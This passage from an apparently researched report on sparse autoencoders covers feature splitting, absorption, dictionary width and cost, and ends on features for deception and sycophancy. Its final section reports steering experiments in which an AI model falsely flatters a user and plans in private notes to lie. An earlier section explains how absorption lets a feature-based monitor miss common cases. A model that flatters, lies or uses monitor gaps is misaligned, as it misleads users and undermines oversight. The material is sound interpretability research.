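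Any such matching depends on what counts as the same feature. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) distinguish three tests: whether two features point in the same direction, fire on the same tokens, or change the output in the same way. They prove that the first two tests can disagree completely, even for SAEs that reconstruct the activations perfectly. Only the last two can apply directly to models of different sizes.

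One-to-one matching also penalises split features. Under Suvorikova and colleagues' formula, if a feature splits into ν equal parts that never fire together, its firing similarity to each part is √(1/ν), or 0.71 for two parts and 0.5 for four. With a threshold of 0.7, the two-part split would count as a match and the four-part split as a loss, though in both cases the parts together cover exactly what the original covered. Suvorikova and colleagues therefore let each feature divide its weight among several partners, choosing the division with the smallest total mismatch. They compared SAEs trained on the same model, but their firing measure requires only a common set of tokens, so it could also be used to compare a 1B model with a 27B one.

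*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) trained a single dictionary for four models of about 1 billion weights each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families, instead of matching features between separate SAEs. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but a given feature number is meant to stand for the same concept in all four. Because the tokenizers split text differently, the SAE takes activations at points where all four token sequences have covered the same text. The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance as separate SAEs, and its features' activations correlated 1.8 times as strongly across models as those of separate SAEs matched after training.

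All four models were the same size, so the experiment did not test how features change with model size. Its method would remove several confounds from a comparison of sizes, because both models would have the same width, features and labels. But training favors features that help to reconstruct every model's activations, so it could leave out concepts that only the larger model has, which are the ones a comparison of sizes is meant to find.

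### A test that could settle the question

The pieces for a decisive experiment exist, and most of its cost would lie in training extra SAEs. It would run as follows.

1. Take Gemma 3 at 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion weights, and read each model at five matching relative depths.
2. For each model and depth, train SAEs at three widths and with three random seeds, on the same text and with the same L0. That makes 4 × 5 × 3 × 3 = 180 SAEs. Every SAE should start from random values. Chen and colleagues cut training costs by 30–50% by starting a larger model's SAE from a smaller model's, but this would make the two dictionaries look alike from the start.
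3. Use Karne's sentences, which are public, and add longer passages, so that overlap can be measured at several text lengths.
4. Compare the models twice, once at equal width and once at equal reconstruction error.
5. Have one language model label the features of every size from examples in several languages, then measure the miss rates.
6. Steer features found in English while the model works in Serbian or Russian, and check whether the meaning of the output changes as it does in English.

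The score should place the translation's overlap on a scale from unrelated text to a rewording in the same language, rather than use the raw overlap. In Karne's results for the 27B model, the overlap is 0.13 for unrelated text, 0.39 for the translation and 0.63 for the rewording, so the translation scores (0.39 − 0.13)/(0.63 − 0.13), or about 52%. This scale would partly cancel out changes that raise or lower all three overlaps, but not splitting by language, which lowers only the translation's overlap. The experiment therefore needs several widths.

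If the score rose from 1B to 27B at every dictionary width, and also at equal reconstruction error, the dictionaries would be an unlikely cause. If it rose only at equal width, the more likely cause would be that the larger models have coarser dictionaries. Steering would then show whether the model uses the shared features.

Researchers would still need to control separately for the amount of training text. They could train small models of several sizes from scratch on identical multilingual text, as Harrasse and colleagues did for a narrower purpose, and compare them after the same number of tokens.

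## What happens to features as the dictionary grows

When researchers widen an SAE's dictionary but keep the same language model, general features split into more specific ones, and new features appear for concepts that the narrower dictionary missed. How abstract a model's features look therefore depends partly on the dictionary width the researchers chose.

### From one base64 feature to many

Bricken and colleagues first described feature splitting in their one-layer model. Their 512-feature dictionary had a single feature for base64 text, which seemed to fire on every base64 token. The 4,096-feature dictionary had three, which together covered roughly the same tokens, and the 16,384-feature dictionary had many more.

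Two of the three features were easy to explain, since one responded more to letters and the other to digits. These two predicted almost the same next tokens, except that the digit feature gave other digits a much lower score. This makes sense because the tokenizer joins neighbouring digits into one token, so a second digit token rarely follows the first. The researchers could not explain the third feature until they decoded the strings that activated it and found ordinary text. They had not been looking for this distinction, and it did not show up in the narrowest dictionary.

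Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a model has some ideal set of features, many of them in tight clusters of similar directions. A dictionary that is too small would return one feature for a whole cluster, representing roughly the same information less precisely, while an unlimited dictionary would return the ideal set. On this account, a narrow dictionary is a summary of a wide one, and finding the "correct" width matters less than it seems. The conjecture also explains some odd features in narrow dictionaries, such as one that fired on every "P" at the start of a word. Wider dictionaries replaced it with many features for "P" in different contexts, each with its own effect on the next token.

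### San Francisco and earthquakes

In Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco feature in a dictionary of one million features, two in a dictionary of four million, and eleven in a dictionary of 34 million. The eleven had more specific meanings than the first feature, and their directions were close to that feature's.

The same part of the activation space contains a group of earthquake features in the two wider dictionaries. The narrowest dictionary has nothing similar there, and none of its nearest features seems to be about earthquakes. Someone who used only that dictionary would have a coarse view of San Francisco, but would have no hint that Sonnet represents earthquakes nearby. Splitting adds detail to what the reader already had, while new features add coverage. (Common concepts tend to get a feature of their own at smaller widths than rare ones.)

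### Why specific features win

The SAE's loss is the reconstruction error plus a penalty on feature activity, and a more specific feature can reduce both. Suppose every token about San Francisco contains a "San Francisco" direction. Half of these tokens also contain a "bridge" direction, and the other half contain a "prison" direction. The three directions are at right angles to each other, and each has strength 1 wherever it appears. The table compares three dictionaries, ignoring the slight shrinkage that the penalty causes.

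| Features in the dictionary | Active per token | Squared error | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One general "San Francisco" feature | 1 | 0.5 | 1.22λ |
| "San Francisco bridge" and "San Francisco prison" | 1 | 0 | 1.41λ |
| "San Francisco", "bridge" and "prison" | 2 | 0 | 2λ |

The single feature points along the average of the two kinds of token, so it matches neither exactly. Moving to two combined features removes an error of 0.5 and adds only 0.19λ to the penalty, which lowers the total loss unless λ is large. The dictionary with three separate features matches how we constructed the data and also reconstructs every token exactly. But it needs two active features per token, each at strength 1, while the combined dictionary needs one at strength √2, or about 1.41, so its penalty is higher. Training therefore favours the combined features and leaves the dictionary with no general feature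 for San Francisco. The general concept is only a component of each combined direction, which is why the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5.

A TopK SAE has no sparsity penalty, but its limit on the number of active features creates the same pressure. If one feature can cover both San Francisco and the bridge, the SAE can use another active feature for something else in the token.

A larger dictionary can also reduce the number of active features when the concepts are independent. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes. Six features can describe every coloured shape with two active at a time, while nine features such as "blue square" can do it with one. Training for sparsity can therefore push an SAE with room for nine features to drop "blue"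 and "square", even if the model handles colour and shape separately.

The same can happen with languages and subjects. A model might store "bridge" in one direction and "this text is Russian" in another, and a wide SAE could still return one feature for "bridge in Russian" and another for "bridge in English". This would help explain why overlap fell when Karne used a wider dictionary for Gemma 3.

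### The "S" feature that skips "short"

Splitting can also be incomplete, so that the general feature stays in the dictionary but no longer fires on cases that a more specific feature now covers. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named this "feature absorption" in *A is for Absorption* (2024). They studied it through spelling because people agree on which words begin with S.

They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts that listed words with their first letters ("tartan has the first letter: T") and ended with a word whose letter the model had to supply. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, for each letter on the model's activations at that last word, then looked in Google's published dictionaries for the feature that best matched each probe.

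At layer 3, one feature looked like a good detector of words that begin with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, where 1 is perfect. But it did not fire on "short", although Gemma can spell the word and the probe classified it correctly. A feature for "short" and its variants fired instead. That feature's cosine similarity with the probe was only 0.12, about a fifth of the first feature's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount along the "starts with S" direction.

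To test whether this affected Gemma's output, Chanin and colleagues set features to zero one at a time. When the word was "short", removing the "short" feature damaged Gemma's ability to name the first letter far more than removing any other feature. Removing only the part of the "short" feature that lay outside the probe's direction had no significant effect. So Gemma represents and uses the fact that "short" begins with S, but the dictionary stores that fact in a feature with a different label.

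They also proved, for a simplified SAE, that absorption lowers the loss whenever one concept always implies another. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 tokens begin with S, that 10 of those are the word "short", and that each concept has its own direction, with strength 1.

- Without absorption, "short" activates both features, and the other 90 words activate only the "S" feature. The total penalty is 90 + 10 × 2 = 110, times λ.
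- With absorption, the "S" feature's encoder subtracts the "short" direction, so on "short" it computes 1 − 1 = 0. The "short" feature writes both directions at once, with a length of 1.41. The total is 90 + 10 × 1.41, or about 104, times λ.

The SAE reconstructs every token perfectly in both cases, so nothing in the loss discourages the gap. (The proof leaves out the length of the feature's direction, which makes the saving larger, at 10 instead of 6.)

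Absorption can be partial. When Chanin and colleagues let the strength of the general concept vary in artificial data, the general feature fired at 0.22 instead of 1 in the cases that the specific feature covered, and did not fire when the general concept was a little weaker than usual. When the specific concept appeared without the general one 5% of the time, the general feature fired at 0.67 when both were present.

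Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and SAEs they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The rate was higher in wider dictionaries and in those with a lower L0. It is probably an underestimate, because their measure counts only cases where the general feature does not activate at all and a single other feature clearly takes its place. Absorption may be unusually common in spelling, though, because a word always has the same first letter. Few abstract concepts have such strict subcategories, so their features may show more partial absorption.

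### What a monitor would miss

Absorption is a problem for anyone who wants to use a general feature as an alarm. Suppose a company monitors a model with a feature labelled "fraud" (the numbers here are invented). In a narrow dictionary, the feature fires on 850 of 1,000 passages that involve fraud. In a wider dictionary, phishing emails (300 passages) and fake invoices (150) have their own features, which absorb these cases, so the "fraud" feature fires on only 400 passages.

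The change doesn't show up in the feature's specificity or its label's score, because everything the feature fires on still involves fraud. The gaps are more likely to be in common, recognisable kinds of fraud, because an SAE is more likely to have dedicated features for those than for obscure ones. The monitor would therefore miss ordinary phishing but catch rarer kinds of fraud. Chanin and colleagues warn about this for features meant to track bias or deceptive behaviour.

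Adding the phishing and invoice features to the monitor would restore its coverage, but the operator would first have to find them among thousands or millions of others. Chanin and colleagues could find the absorbing features because they had a probe trained on labelled words. An operator with enough labelled examples of fraud could train a similar probe and use it as the monitor instead. On the spelling task, the probe outperformed every SAE feature. An SAE feature is most attractive as a monitor when labelled examples are scarce, but that scarcity also makes its gaps hardest to detect.

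Absorption might also explain some of the cross-language failures in the previous section. The feature labelled "damage" may have missed a sentence in Cyrillic Serbian because a feature for Cyrillic text fired in its place. Karne's test can't distinguish this from the possibility that the model represents the Cyrillic sentence differently.

### Whether there is a right set of features

If the conjecture of Bricken and colleagues is correct, wider dictionaries should get closer to one ideal list of features. Leask and colleagues call such a list canonical if it is unique, complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (none of its features breaks down into simpler ones). They tested completeness and atomicity, mostly on GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, using eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 features.

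To test whether a dictionary was complete, the researchers used a method called stitching, which adds a feature from a wider dictionary to a narrower one. If the reconstruction improves, the feature is novel, because it carries information the narrower dictionary lacked. If the reconstruction gets worse, the narrower dictionary already had that information and the added feature duplicates it. The researchers could not try every combination, so they classed a feature as novel if its direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every feature in the narrower dictionary.

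Of the 1,536 features in the second-narrowest dictionary, 657 were new compared with the narrowest. One fired on the phrase "make sure", and its closest counterparts had a similarity of only about 0.3. The narrowest dictionary's error was 3.29 on text where this feature fired and 2.70 elsewhere, so it was missing something the new feature captured. The earthquake features in Sonnet look like the same phenomenon on a much larger scale. The error fell from 2.72 to 2.22 with the first doubling of width and from 1.21 to 1.14 with the last, so reconstruction was still improving slowly at the widest setting.

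To test whether features are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the 49,152 features in one GPT-2 dictionary. It had to rebuild each direction using about four of 2,304 components. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into components for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. The components of a rugby feature included sports, Ireland and words that begin with R.

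When GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, was given only the descriptions of a feature's components, it picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing. The components also resembled the features of an ordinary dictionary of similar size. Wide dictionaries therefore seem to contain combinations of the features that narrow dictionaries list separately. Bricken and colleagues had already noticed that features at one width can both split and merge at the next, so refinement is more complicated than a branching tree.

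The evidence against completeness is stronger than the evidence against atomicity. The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the directions, and the remaining 45% could include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. A model with an indivisible concept of Einstein might still place it near its concepts of scientists and of Germany, and a meta-SAE would then list these as components. Like any other SAE, the meta-SAE is biased towards short lists of components, whether or not the model itself uses them.

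Leask and colleagues studied only two language models and no dictionaries as wide as Sonnet's, and they are unsure whether canonical units exist. They advise trying several widths and choosing the one that best suits the task. Even at a fixed width, the features may not be unique, since Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs trained on the same data can share fewer than half of them.

### Nested dictionaries

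The pressure to drop general features comes from the training loss, so changing the loss may relieve it. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train several dictionaries inside one another, like Russian dolls. The first few hundred features must reconstruct the activation on their own, the first few thousand must do so too, and so on up to the full dictionary. The loss adds up the errors of all the levels:

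L = Σ_m ‖x − x̂_m‖²,

where x̂_m is the reconstruction from the first m features only. (A small extra term keeps features from dying.)

This increases the reconstruction error from absorption. For example, an inner dictionary might have only the "S" feature, while an outer one also has "short". If the "S" feature doesn't fire on "short", the inner dictionary reconstructs nothing, and its squared error is 2. If it fires, the inner error is 1. The outer dictionary reconstructs the word perfectly in both cases, so absorption adds 1 to the total error. Absorption reduces the penalty used earlier by only 0.59λ, so it now lowers the total loss only if λ is above about 1.7.

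On artificial data in which some features imply others, a standard SAE's general features stopped firing when a more specific feature was present, while those of a Matryoshka SAE kept firing. Bussmann and colleagues also trained standard SAEs on a small model of children's stories. In the SAE with 300 features, one fired on "she", "girl" and names such as Lily and Sue. In the SAE with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature did not fire on "Lily", which had its own feature.

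On Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka SAEs had much less absorption than standard ones at the same L0 of 40. They were also better for identifying a concept from a few features and for removing a chosen concept from the model. As the dictionary grew, these scores often held steady or improved, while those of other designs tended to get worse. However, Matryoshka SAEs were slightly less accurate at reconstruction and took somewhat longer to train.

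*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports a similar pattern of gains on SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs. But it notes that nesting does not guarantee the same useful features will return in another training run or at a different L0. Nesting also does not fully remove the choice of width, because researchers still set the sizes of the inner dictionaries or the range from which training draws them. An inner dictionary of 500 features would keep different concepts at the general level than one of 5,000.

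### One model, more or less abstract

The best-known examples from Sonnet show how much a dictionary's width can affect a reader's impression of the model's concepts. The features for code errors, addition, transport infrastructure, sadness and inner conflict all come from the narrowest dictionary of Templeton and colleagues, while those for the Golden Gate Bridge, Rwanda, Belgium and Iceland come from the widest. Someone who saw only the second group would think that Sonnet's concepts were mostly about particular places. These examples are only suggestive, because the researchers did not choose them to compare widths.

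A specific feature can still be abstract. The bridge feature has a narrow subject, yet it fires on text in six languages and on a photograph. A wider dictionary can split a "San Francisco" feature into features for individual landmarks, each as independent of language as the original. Width reduces abstraction, as this report uses the term, only when features split by form, for instance into English and Russian versions. Both kinds of split can lower the loss, and the one that leaves the smaller error comes first. The number of features a wide dictionary has for one topic is therefore little evidence about abstraction unless we also know how those features differ.

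The design of the dictionary can matter as much as its width. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of SAE on the same layer of Qwen3.5 9B, using the same text and 65,536 features for each. The standard kind encoded one token at a time, while another encoded the average activation over a passage of 32 to 512 tokens. The researchers drew 1,000 features at random from each SAE and counted a feature as high-level if its strongest examples shared a concept that no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase, could explain.

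Only 17.2% of the standard SAE's features passed this test, compared with 34.8% for the SAE that read averages. The SAE that read averages also detected 66% of passages where a model abandons one line of reasoning for another, with telltale words such as "wait" removed, while the standard one detected fewer than 5%. Averaging blurs details of individual tokens, so the features naturally describe passages instead of words, and such features may suit the test better. Both SAEs were used on the same language model, so its size did not cause the difference, though many readers would have credited size if a larger model had shown twice the share of high-level features.

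### What several widths reveal

Defenders of SAEs can answer that the way features split is information about the model. In the one-layer model, splits often matched differences in what the model predicted. Bricken and colleagues found that a feature for abstract algebra and topology made "quotient" and "subgroup" more likely, while one for gravitation and field theory made "gauge" and "Lagrangian" more likely. An arbitrary division of technical prose would be unlikely to match the model's predictions this way. Bricken and colleagues suggest starting with a coarse dictionary to see the main categories of a model's behaviour, then using finer ones for detail, which may be the only practical way to read a very large dictionary.

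Even absorption may be useful, because it leaves a trace in the weights. The "starts with S" feature's encoder excludes "short", while the "short" feature's direction includes "starts with S". Chanin and colleagues suggest that researchers could use this mismatch to identify which concepts a model represents as special cases of others, though they note that it can have other causes.

Such a hierarchy is evidence about the model only if it comes from the activations. Marcílio-Jr and Eler built a map of SmolLM2's features that users can explore from broad groups down to single features. The map groups one dictionary's features by the similarity of their labels. This makes it a good way to search the dictionary, but the groups reflect the labelling model's wording as well as SmolLM2's concepts. A hierarchy built from dictionaries of several widths avoids this problem, but it still depends on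 the SAE's training text, since common topics split earlier than rare ones.

This suggests comparing small and large models by how far the dictionary can widen before a shared feature splits. Suppose a feature for floods covers English and Russian in both models at a width of 16,000, but splits by language at 65,000 in the small model and is still whole at 262,000 in the large one. That would be better evidence of greater abstraction in the large model than an overlap score at any single width. The test would still have to be repeated at equal reconstruction error, because a larger model may have more concepts competing for the same number of dictionary features, which would delay the split.

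## How many features a larger model needs

Even a very wide dictionary may cover only part of what a model represents. If larger models represent more, their dictionaries have to grow too. Otherwise a person who reads every label will understand a smaller share of a large model than of a small one, however abstract the features are.

### Boroughs without a feature

Claude 3 Sonnet can list every London borough when asked, and can name tens of streets in many of them. Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of the 32 boroughs in their widest dictionary, which has room for 34 million features. That leaves roughly 13 boroughs that Sonnet can name but that have no matching feature in the dictionary.

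To search for a concept, the researchers ran a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" through Sonnet and took the five features that fired most strongly on the last token. Sonnet labelled these features, and a person judged whether any label named the concept, or part of it, as the feature's main subject. This search misses features that fall outside the top five or have poor labels, so true coverage may be somewhat higher.

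The reconstruction can also keep information about a concept that has no feature of its own. Templeton and colleagues point out that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together specify New York City. But someone searching the labels for New York City would find nothing, and would have to guess which combination stands for it.

### How rare a concept can be

How often a concept appears in text explains many of the gaps. Templeton and colleagues took 100–200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They chose concepts that one unambiguous word can express, and counted how often each word occurs in text similar to the SAE's training data. Frequently mentioned elements almost always had a feature, while rarely mentioned ones did not.

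The frequency at which a concept had a 50% chance of getting a feature was similar in all four categories. In each of the three dictionaries, it was slightly below one divided by the number of features that were not dead.

| Dictionary width | Dead features | Live features | Even chance of a feature at slightly below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 in 1.0 million tokens |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million tokens |
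| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | 1 in 12 million tokens |

Dead features therefore directly reduce coverage. The widest dictionary has 32 times as many features as the narrowest, but only about 11 times as many live ones. By the same rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live features, roughly 85 times as many as the widest one has.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, give a simple model that helps explain the rule. Suppose concept i occurs on a fraction p_i of tokens, and each occurrence adds 1 to the loss if the concept has no feature, or a smaller penalty λ if it has one. Giving concept i a feature then reduces the average loss per token by p_i(1 − λ), so an SAE with N features does best by covering the N most common concepts. Templeton and colleagues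 suspect a link with Zipf's law, by which the i-th most common item has a frequency of about c/i for some constant c. The rarest concept covered would then have a frequency of about c/N, which matches the rule if c is slightly below 1.

An SAE also can't learn a concept that never appears in its training data. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) calculate that a sample of U independent tokens has a (1 − p)^U chance of omitting a concept of frequency p. A sample of 320 million tokens would have a 73% chance of omitting a concept that occurs once per billion tokens, and training on the same sample repeatedly would not help.

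The usual test for dead features fails for concepts this rare. It checks whether a feature activates in a sample of 10 million tokens, but a working feature for a once-in-a-billion concept would not activate about 99% of the time. Some of the 65% of features counted as dead in the widest dictionary may therefore be working features for rare concepts.

### What a wider dictionary costs

The compute needed to train an SAE grows with its number of features, or width, times the number of training steps. If each feature needs a fixed number of examples, the training data must grow in proportion to the width, and the compute in proportion to the square of the width. On Llama 3.1 8B, Koriagin and colleagues found that doubling the width roughly doubled the number of distinct activations needed to reach the best result.

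Gao and colleagues found slower growth. On GPT-4, the number of tokens an autoencoder needed to converge rose as about n^0.65, where n is the autoencoder's width. They note that this can't continue indefinitely, because the number of tokens per feature would approach zero.

The largest GPT-4 dictionary in "Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" had 16 million features and trained on 40 billion tokens, or 2,500 tokens per feature. Only 7% of its features were dead, leaving about 15 million live features, more than Sonnet's dictionary, which was twice as wide. Scaling it up to a billion features would take about 600 billion tokens and 900 times the compute at the slower rate, or 2.5 trillion tokens and 3,900 times the compute if tokens grow in proportion to features. These are rough extrapolations for a single layer.

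Templeton and colleagues think they are quite likely orders of magnitude short of finding all of Sonnet's features. They expect that finding them all, in every layer, would take much more compute than training Sonnet did. One remedy they suggest is a mixture of experts, which runs only part of the dictionary on each token. Training an SAE can also require several terabytes of stored activations. Koriagin and colleagues report cutting this storage by a factor of 8 to 64, with negligible loss of quality, by reusing a smaller sample. The SAE still processes the same total number of tokens, so this doesn't reduce the compute for training it.

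Anthropic's 2025 transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features across all the model's layers, which is no more than Sonnet's largest dictionary has.

### How much of GPT-4 the dictionary preserves

To test how much their SAE leaves out, Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstructions. GPT-4's text-prediction loss rose to the level they would expect from a model trained with 10% of its pretraining compute.

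The same dictionary scores 98.2% on an older measure. That measure takes the increase in loss from setting the activations to zero, which ruins the model, and reports how much of that increase the reconstruction avoids. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the loss is normally 2.0, 10.0 with zeroed activations, and 2.144 with reconstructions. The reconstruction avoids 7.856 of the 8 points of increase, or 98.2%. But loss falls slowly as training compute grows, so a loss of 2.144 instead of 2.0 may still be the difference between a large model and a much smaller one.

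The compute measure is more useful for judging opacity. It suggests that the dictionary misses much of what distinguishes GPT-4 from less capable models. It can't show which abilities the dictionary misses, and the figure might be different at another layer.

Even the 10% overstates what a person could read, because it counts features whether or not anyone can explain them. Gao and colleagues say that many of the features' activations, especially in GPT-4, don't yet fit a single concept well enough. In a stricter test on GPT-2 small, they explained each feature with a pattern of tokens, with gaps that any token could fill. They then predicted the feature's activation from that pattern and rebuilt the model's activations from the predictions. With the rebuilt activations, GPT-2 small predicted text better than a baseline that used only pairs of adjacent tokens, and wider dictionaries with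 fewer active features did best. Repeating this test on models of several sizes would show whether the readable share falls as models grow.

### Error that more features don't remove

Wider dictionaries reduce the reconstruction error, but with diminishing returns. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula, known as a scaling law, to the error of their GPT-4 dictionaries with n features, k of them active on each token:

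L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

L is the share of the variance left unexplained. The first term shrinks as the dictionary widens, but the second doesn't depend on n, so it sets a lower limit on L. The table applies the formula with k = 128. The widths in the last two rows are far larger than those Gao and colleagues trained.

| Width | Error that shrinks with width | Floor | Total error |
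|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 16 million | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| 1 billion | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

By this formula, going from 16 million to a billion features would remove only about a seventh of the remaining error. Gao and colleagues suggest that the floor may come from activity without the sparse structure that an SAE assumes, such as noise. The error also depends on how many features are active on each token. Koriagin and colleagues estimated that SAEs with 32 active features per token could never explain more than 76.0% of the variance at one layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Another type of SAE, with about 100 active features per token, explained 76.3% with a dictionary of only 32,000 features. Using more active features captures more of the model but gives a reader more to interpret on every token.

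In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied SAE error, the part of the activations that SAEs leave unexplained, in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They call this part "dark matter". For each SAE, they fitted a linear map to predict the error vector from the original activation. These maps predicted about half of the error, with a range of 15% to 72%.

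Missing features would produce this kind of predictable error. If a dictionary lacks a feature for a particular borough, the error contains the borough's direction whenever the model represents that borough, and a linear map can recover the direction from the activation. Widening the dictionaries at a fixed L0 shrank the linear part of the error, as expected if the new features were filling gaps. The nonlinear part stayed roughly constant in the middle layers but seemed to fall somewhat in other layers.

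To check whether the two parts differ in kind, Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each. The one trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the other, and its labels scored about 5 percentage points lower. These differences are modest, but a better method of choosing which features to activate also left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. This supports the idea that the nonlinear part doesn't consist mainly of features that a wider dictionary would capture. Both parts damaged the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size, so the nonlinear part isn't harmless noise.

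Wide and narrow SAEs also mostly did poorly on the same tokens, so if one SAE explains a passage badly, a wider one is unlikely to explain it well.

### Features spent on continuous concepts

Some live features may not stand for separate concepts. A model can represent a continuous quantity as a curve or surface, which Michaud and colleagues call a feature manifold. They trained small SAEs on points around a circle. With 4, 8 or 24 features, each feature covered its own arc, and shorter arcs lowered the loss slightly.

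A common manifold could therefore use up features that would otherwise cover rare concepts. In the mathematical model of Michaud and colleagues, the loss on a manifold with n features falls as n^−β, and the frequency of the i-th most common concept falls as i^−(1+α). If β is smaller than α, adding features to common manifolds pays better than covering new concepts, and the number of concepts covered by N features grows only as

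D(N) ∝ N^((1+β)/(1+α)).

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the number of concepts covered grows as the 0.7 power of the dictionary's width, so a dictionary ten times as wide covers only about five times as many concepts. In a simulation where the most common concept was a manifold and all the others were simple directions, 100 million features covered only 3 million concepts.

Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs spend many features on a single manifold, and their own experiments give reasons to doubt it. On hollow spheres, where every point has the same strength, the loss kept falling slowly as features were added. When the strength varied too, which they consider more realistic, the loss stopped falling after about two features per dimension, so a circle, which spans two dimensions, would use about four. Dividing a manifold finely should produce many features that point in nearly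 the same direction, and they found few of these in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. If real SAEs do divide manifolds this way, the 12 million live features in Sonnet's dictionary cover fewer than 12 million concepts.

### Sharing against wider knowledge

Sharing features lowers the number a larger model needs, but its wider knowledge raises it. Researchers have measured the combined effect and found that larger models need more features overall.

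Gao and colleagues' finding that larger models need wider dictionaries for the same error comes from a series of models that share GPT-4's architecture and training setup. Each increase in width also helped the larger models less. To see why this matters, suppose the error falls as n^−0.20 in a small model and n^−0.15 in a large one. Cutting the error by a fifth then takes a dictionary about 3 times as wide for the small model and 4.4 times as wide for the large one. (These exponents are invented, and the calculation ignores the floor.)

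Koriagin and colleagues' SAEs, with about 32,000 features and 32 active per token, explained 79.6% of the variance in Qwen3 1.7B and 74.3% in Qwen3 8B. On Llama 3.1 8B, going from 32,000 features to 128,000 raised the variance explained by only about 4 points. If Qwen is similar, the larger model would need more than four times as many features to close the 5.3-point gap. Some of the gap may come from the choice of layer, because the variance explained differed by about 3 points between layers of Llama.

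Neither experiment shows how many features sharing saved or how many extra features wider knowledge required. Some of the extra error may arise because a larger model may represent more concepts at once, so a limit of 32 active features would hurt it more even if it knew nothing extra. Anthropic's comparison of Haiku with a smaller model measured sharing separately, but not how many features sharing saved. The borough test could measure knowledge separately by comparing what each model can state with what its dictionary covers, but Templeton and colleagues ran it only on Sonnet.

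The frequency rule gives a rough idea of how much sharing features across languages can reduce the number of live features needed. A shared feature fires on mentions of a concept in every language. English accounts for 40–45% of the web pages in the crawl that Karne cites. If mentions of a concept follow the same split, a shared feature fires a little over twice as often as an English-only one, so it should appear in a dictionary with a little under half as many live features. Covering concepts ten times as rare takes ten times as many live features, which far outweighs that reduction.

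Sharing features across languages matters much more for small languages. Serbian accounts for under 0.3% of those pages, so a separate Serbian feature for the same concept would need a dictionary with more than 300 times as many live features as a shared feature would. Templeton and colleagues tested their rule only on single words, so applying it to whole concepts across languages is an extrapolation.

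## Features for deception and sycophancy as evidence of what a model wants

A dictionary with a feature for every concept might still not show what a model is trying to do. For safety, this is the worst kind of opacity, because a system with harmful aims could behave well whenever it expected to be checked. Some of the most abstract features researchers have found concern conduct, such as flattery, secrecy and betrayal. These features seem to offer a way to read a model's aims from its internals, but their presence alone doesn't show that the model has harmful aims, because it also needs these concepts to follow the plot of a spy novel.

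### Betrayal and flattery in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues searched Sonnet's dictionaries for features related to possible harm, mostly by writing prompts on a theme and checking which features fired. The largest dictionary has features for manipulation, self-improving AI, biding one's time while hiding one's strength, and "treacherous turns", in which someone cooperates only until betrayal benefits them. The smallest has one for secrecy and one for sycophantic praise.

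The texts that most strongly activate these features are mainly about people. The treacherous-turn feature fires on a buyer who changes course once a deal is complete, on a prosecutor who need not keep a promise after the accused confesses, and on a website that brings in advertising once it dominates its market. These cases have little in common except the betrayal, so the feature is abstract. The praise feature fires on courtiers flattering an emperor.

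Steering shows that the features also affect what Sonnet writes. When a user claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses", Sonnet normally replied that it was old and well known. With the praise feature set to five times its maximum activation, Sonnet called the user an "unmatched genius" and the saying one of the greatest ever spoken. With the secrecy feature at the same strength, Sonnet planned in its private notes to lie to the user.

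Templeton and colleagues warn that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. The texts that activate the features are evidence that Sonnet knows about lies, and the steering results are evidence that it can lie. Neither shows how often Sonnet lies without steering, and strong enough steering can produce behavior that the model's training discourages. When the researchers set a feature for hatred to 20 times its maximum activation, Sonnet alternated between racist abuse and condemning itself for it. They call their features plausibly useful for safety but say they haven't shown that any are actually useful.

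In another experiment, researchers asked Sonnet questions about itself, such as "What's going on in your head?", and removed the features that also fired on a question about the weather. The remaining features included ones for AI that escapes human control, for being trapped, for ghosts and souls, and for people who insincerely say they are fine. A reader could easily misinterpret these features as evidence of what Sonnet wants or feels, because Sonnet may use the feature for dangerous AI to explain that it is harmless, and features for emotion to say that it has none.

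### Three readings of an active deception feature

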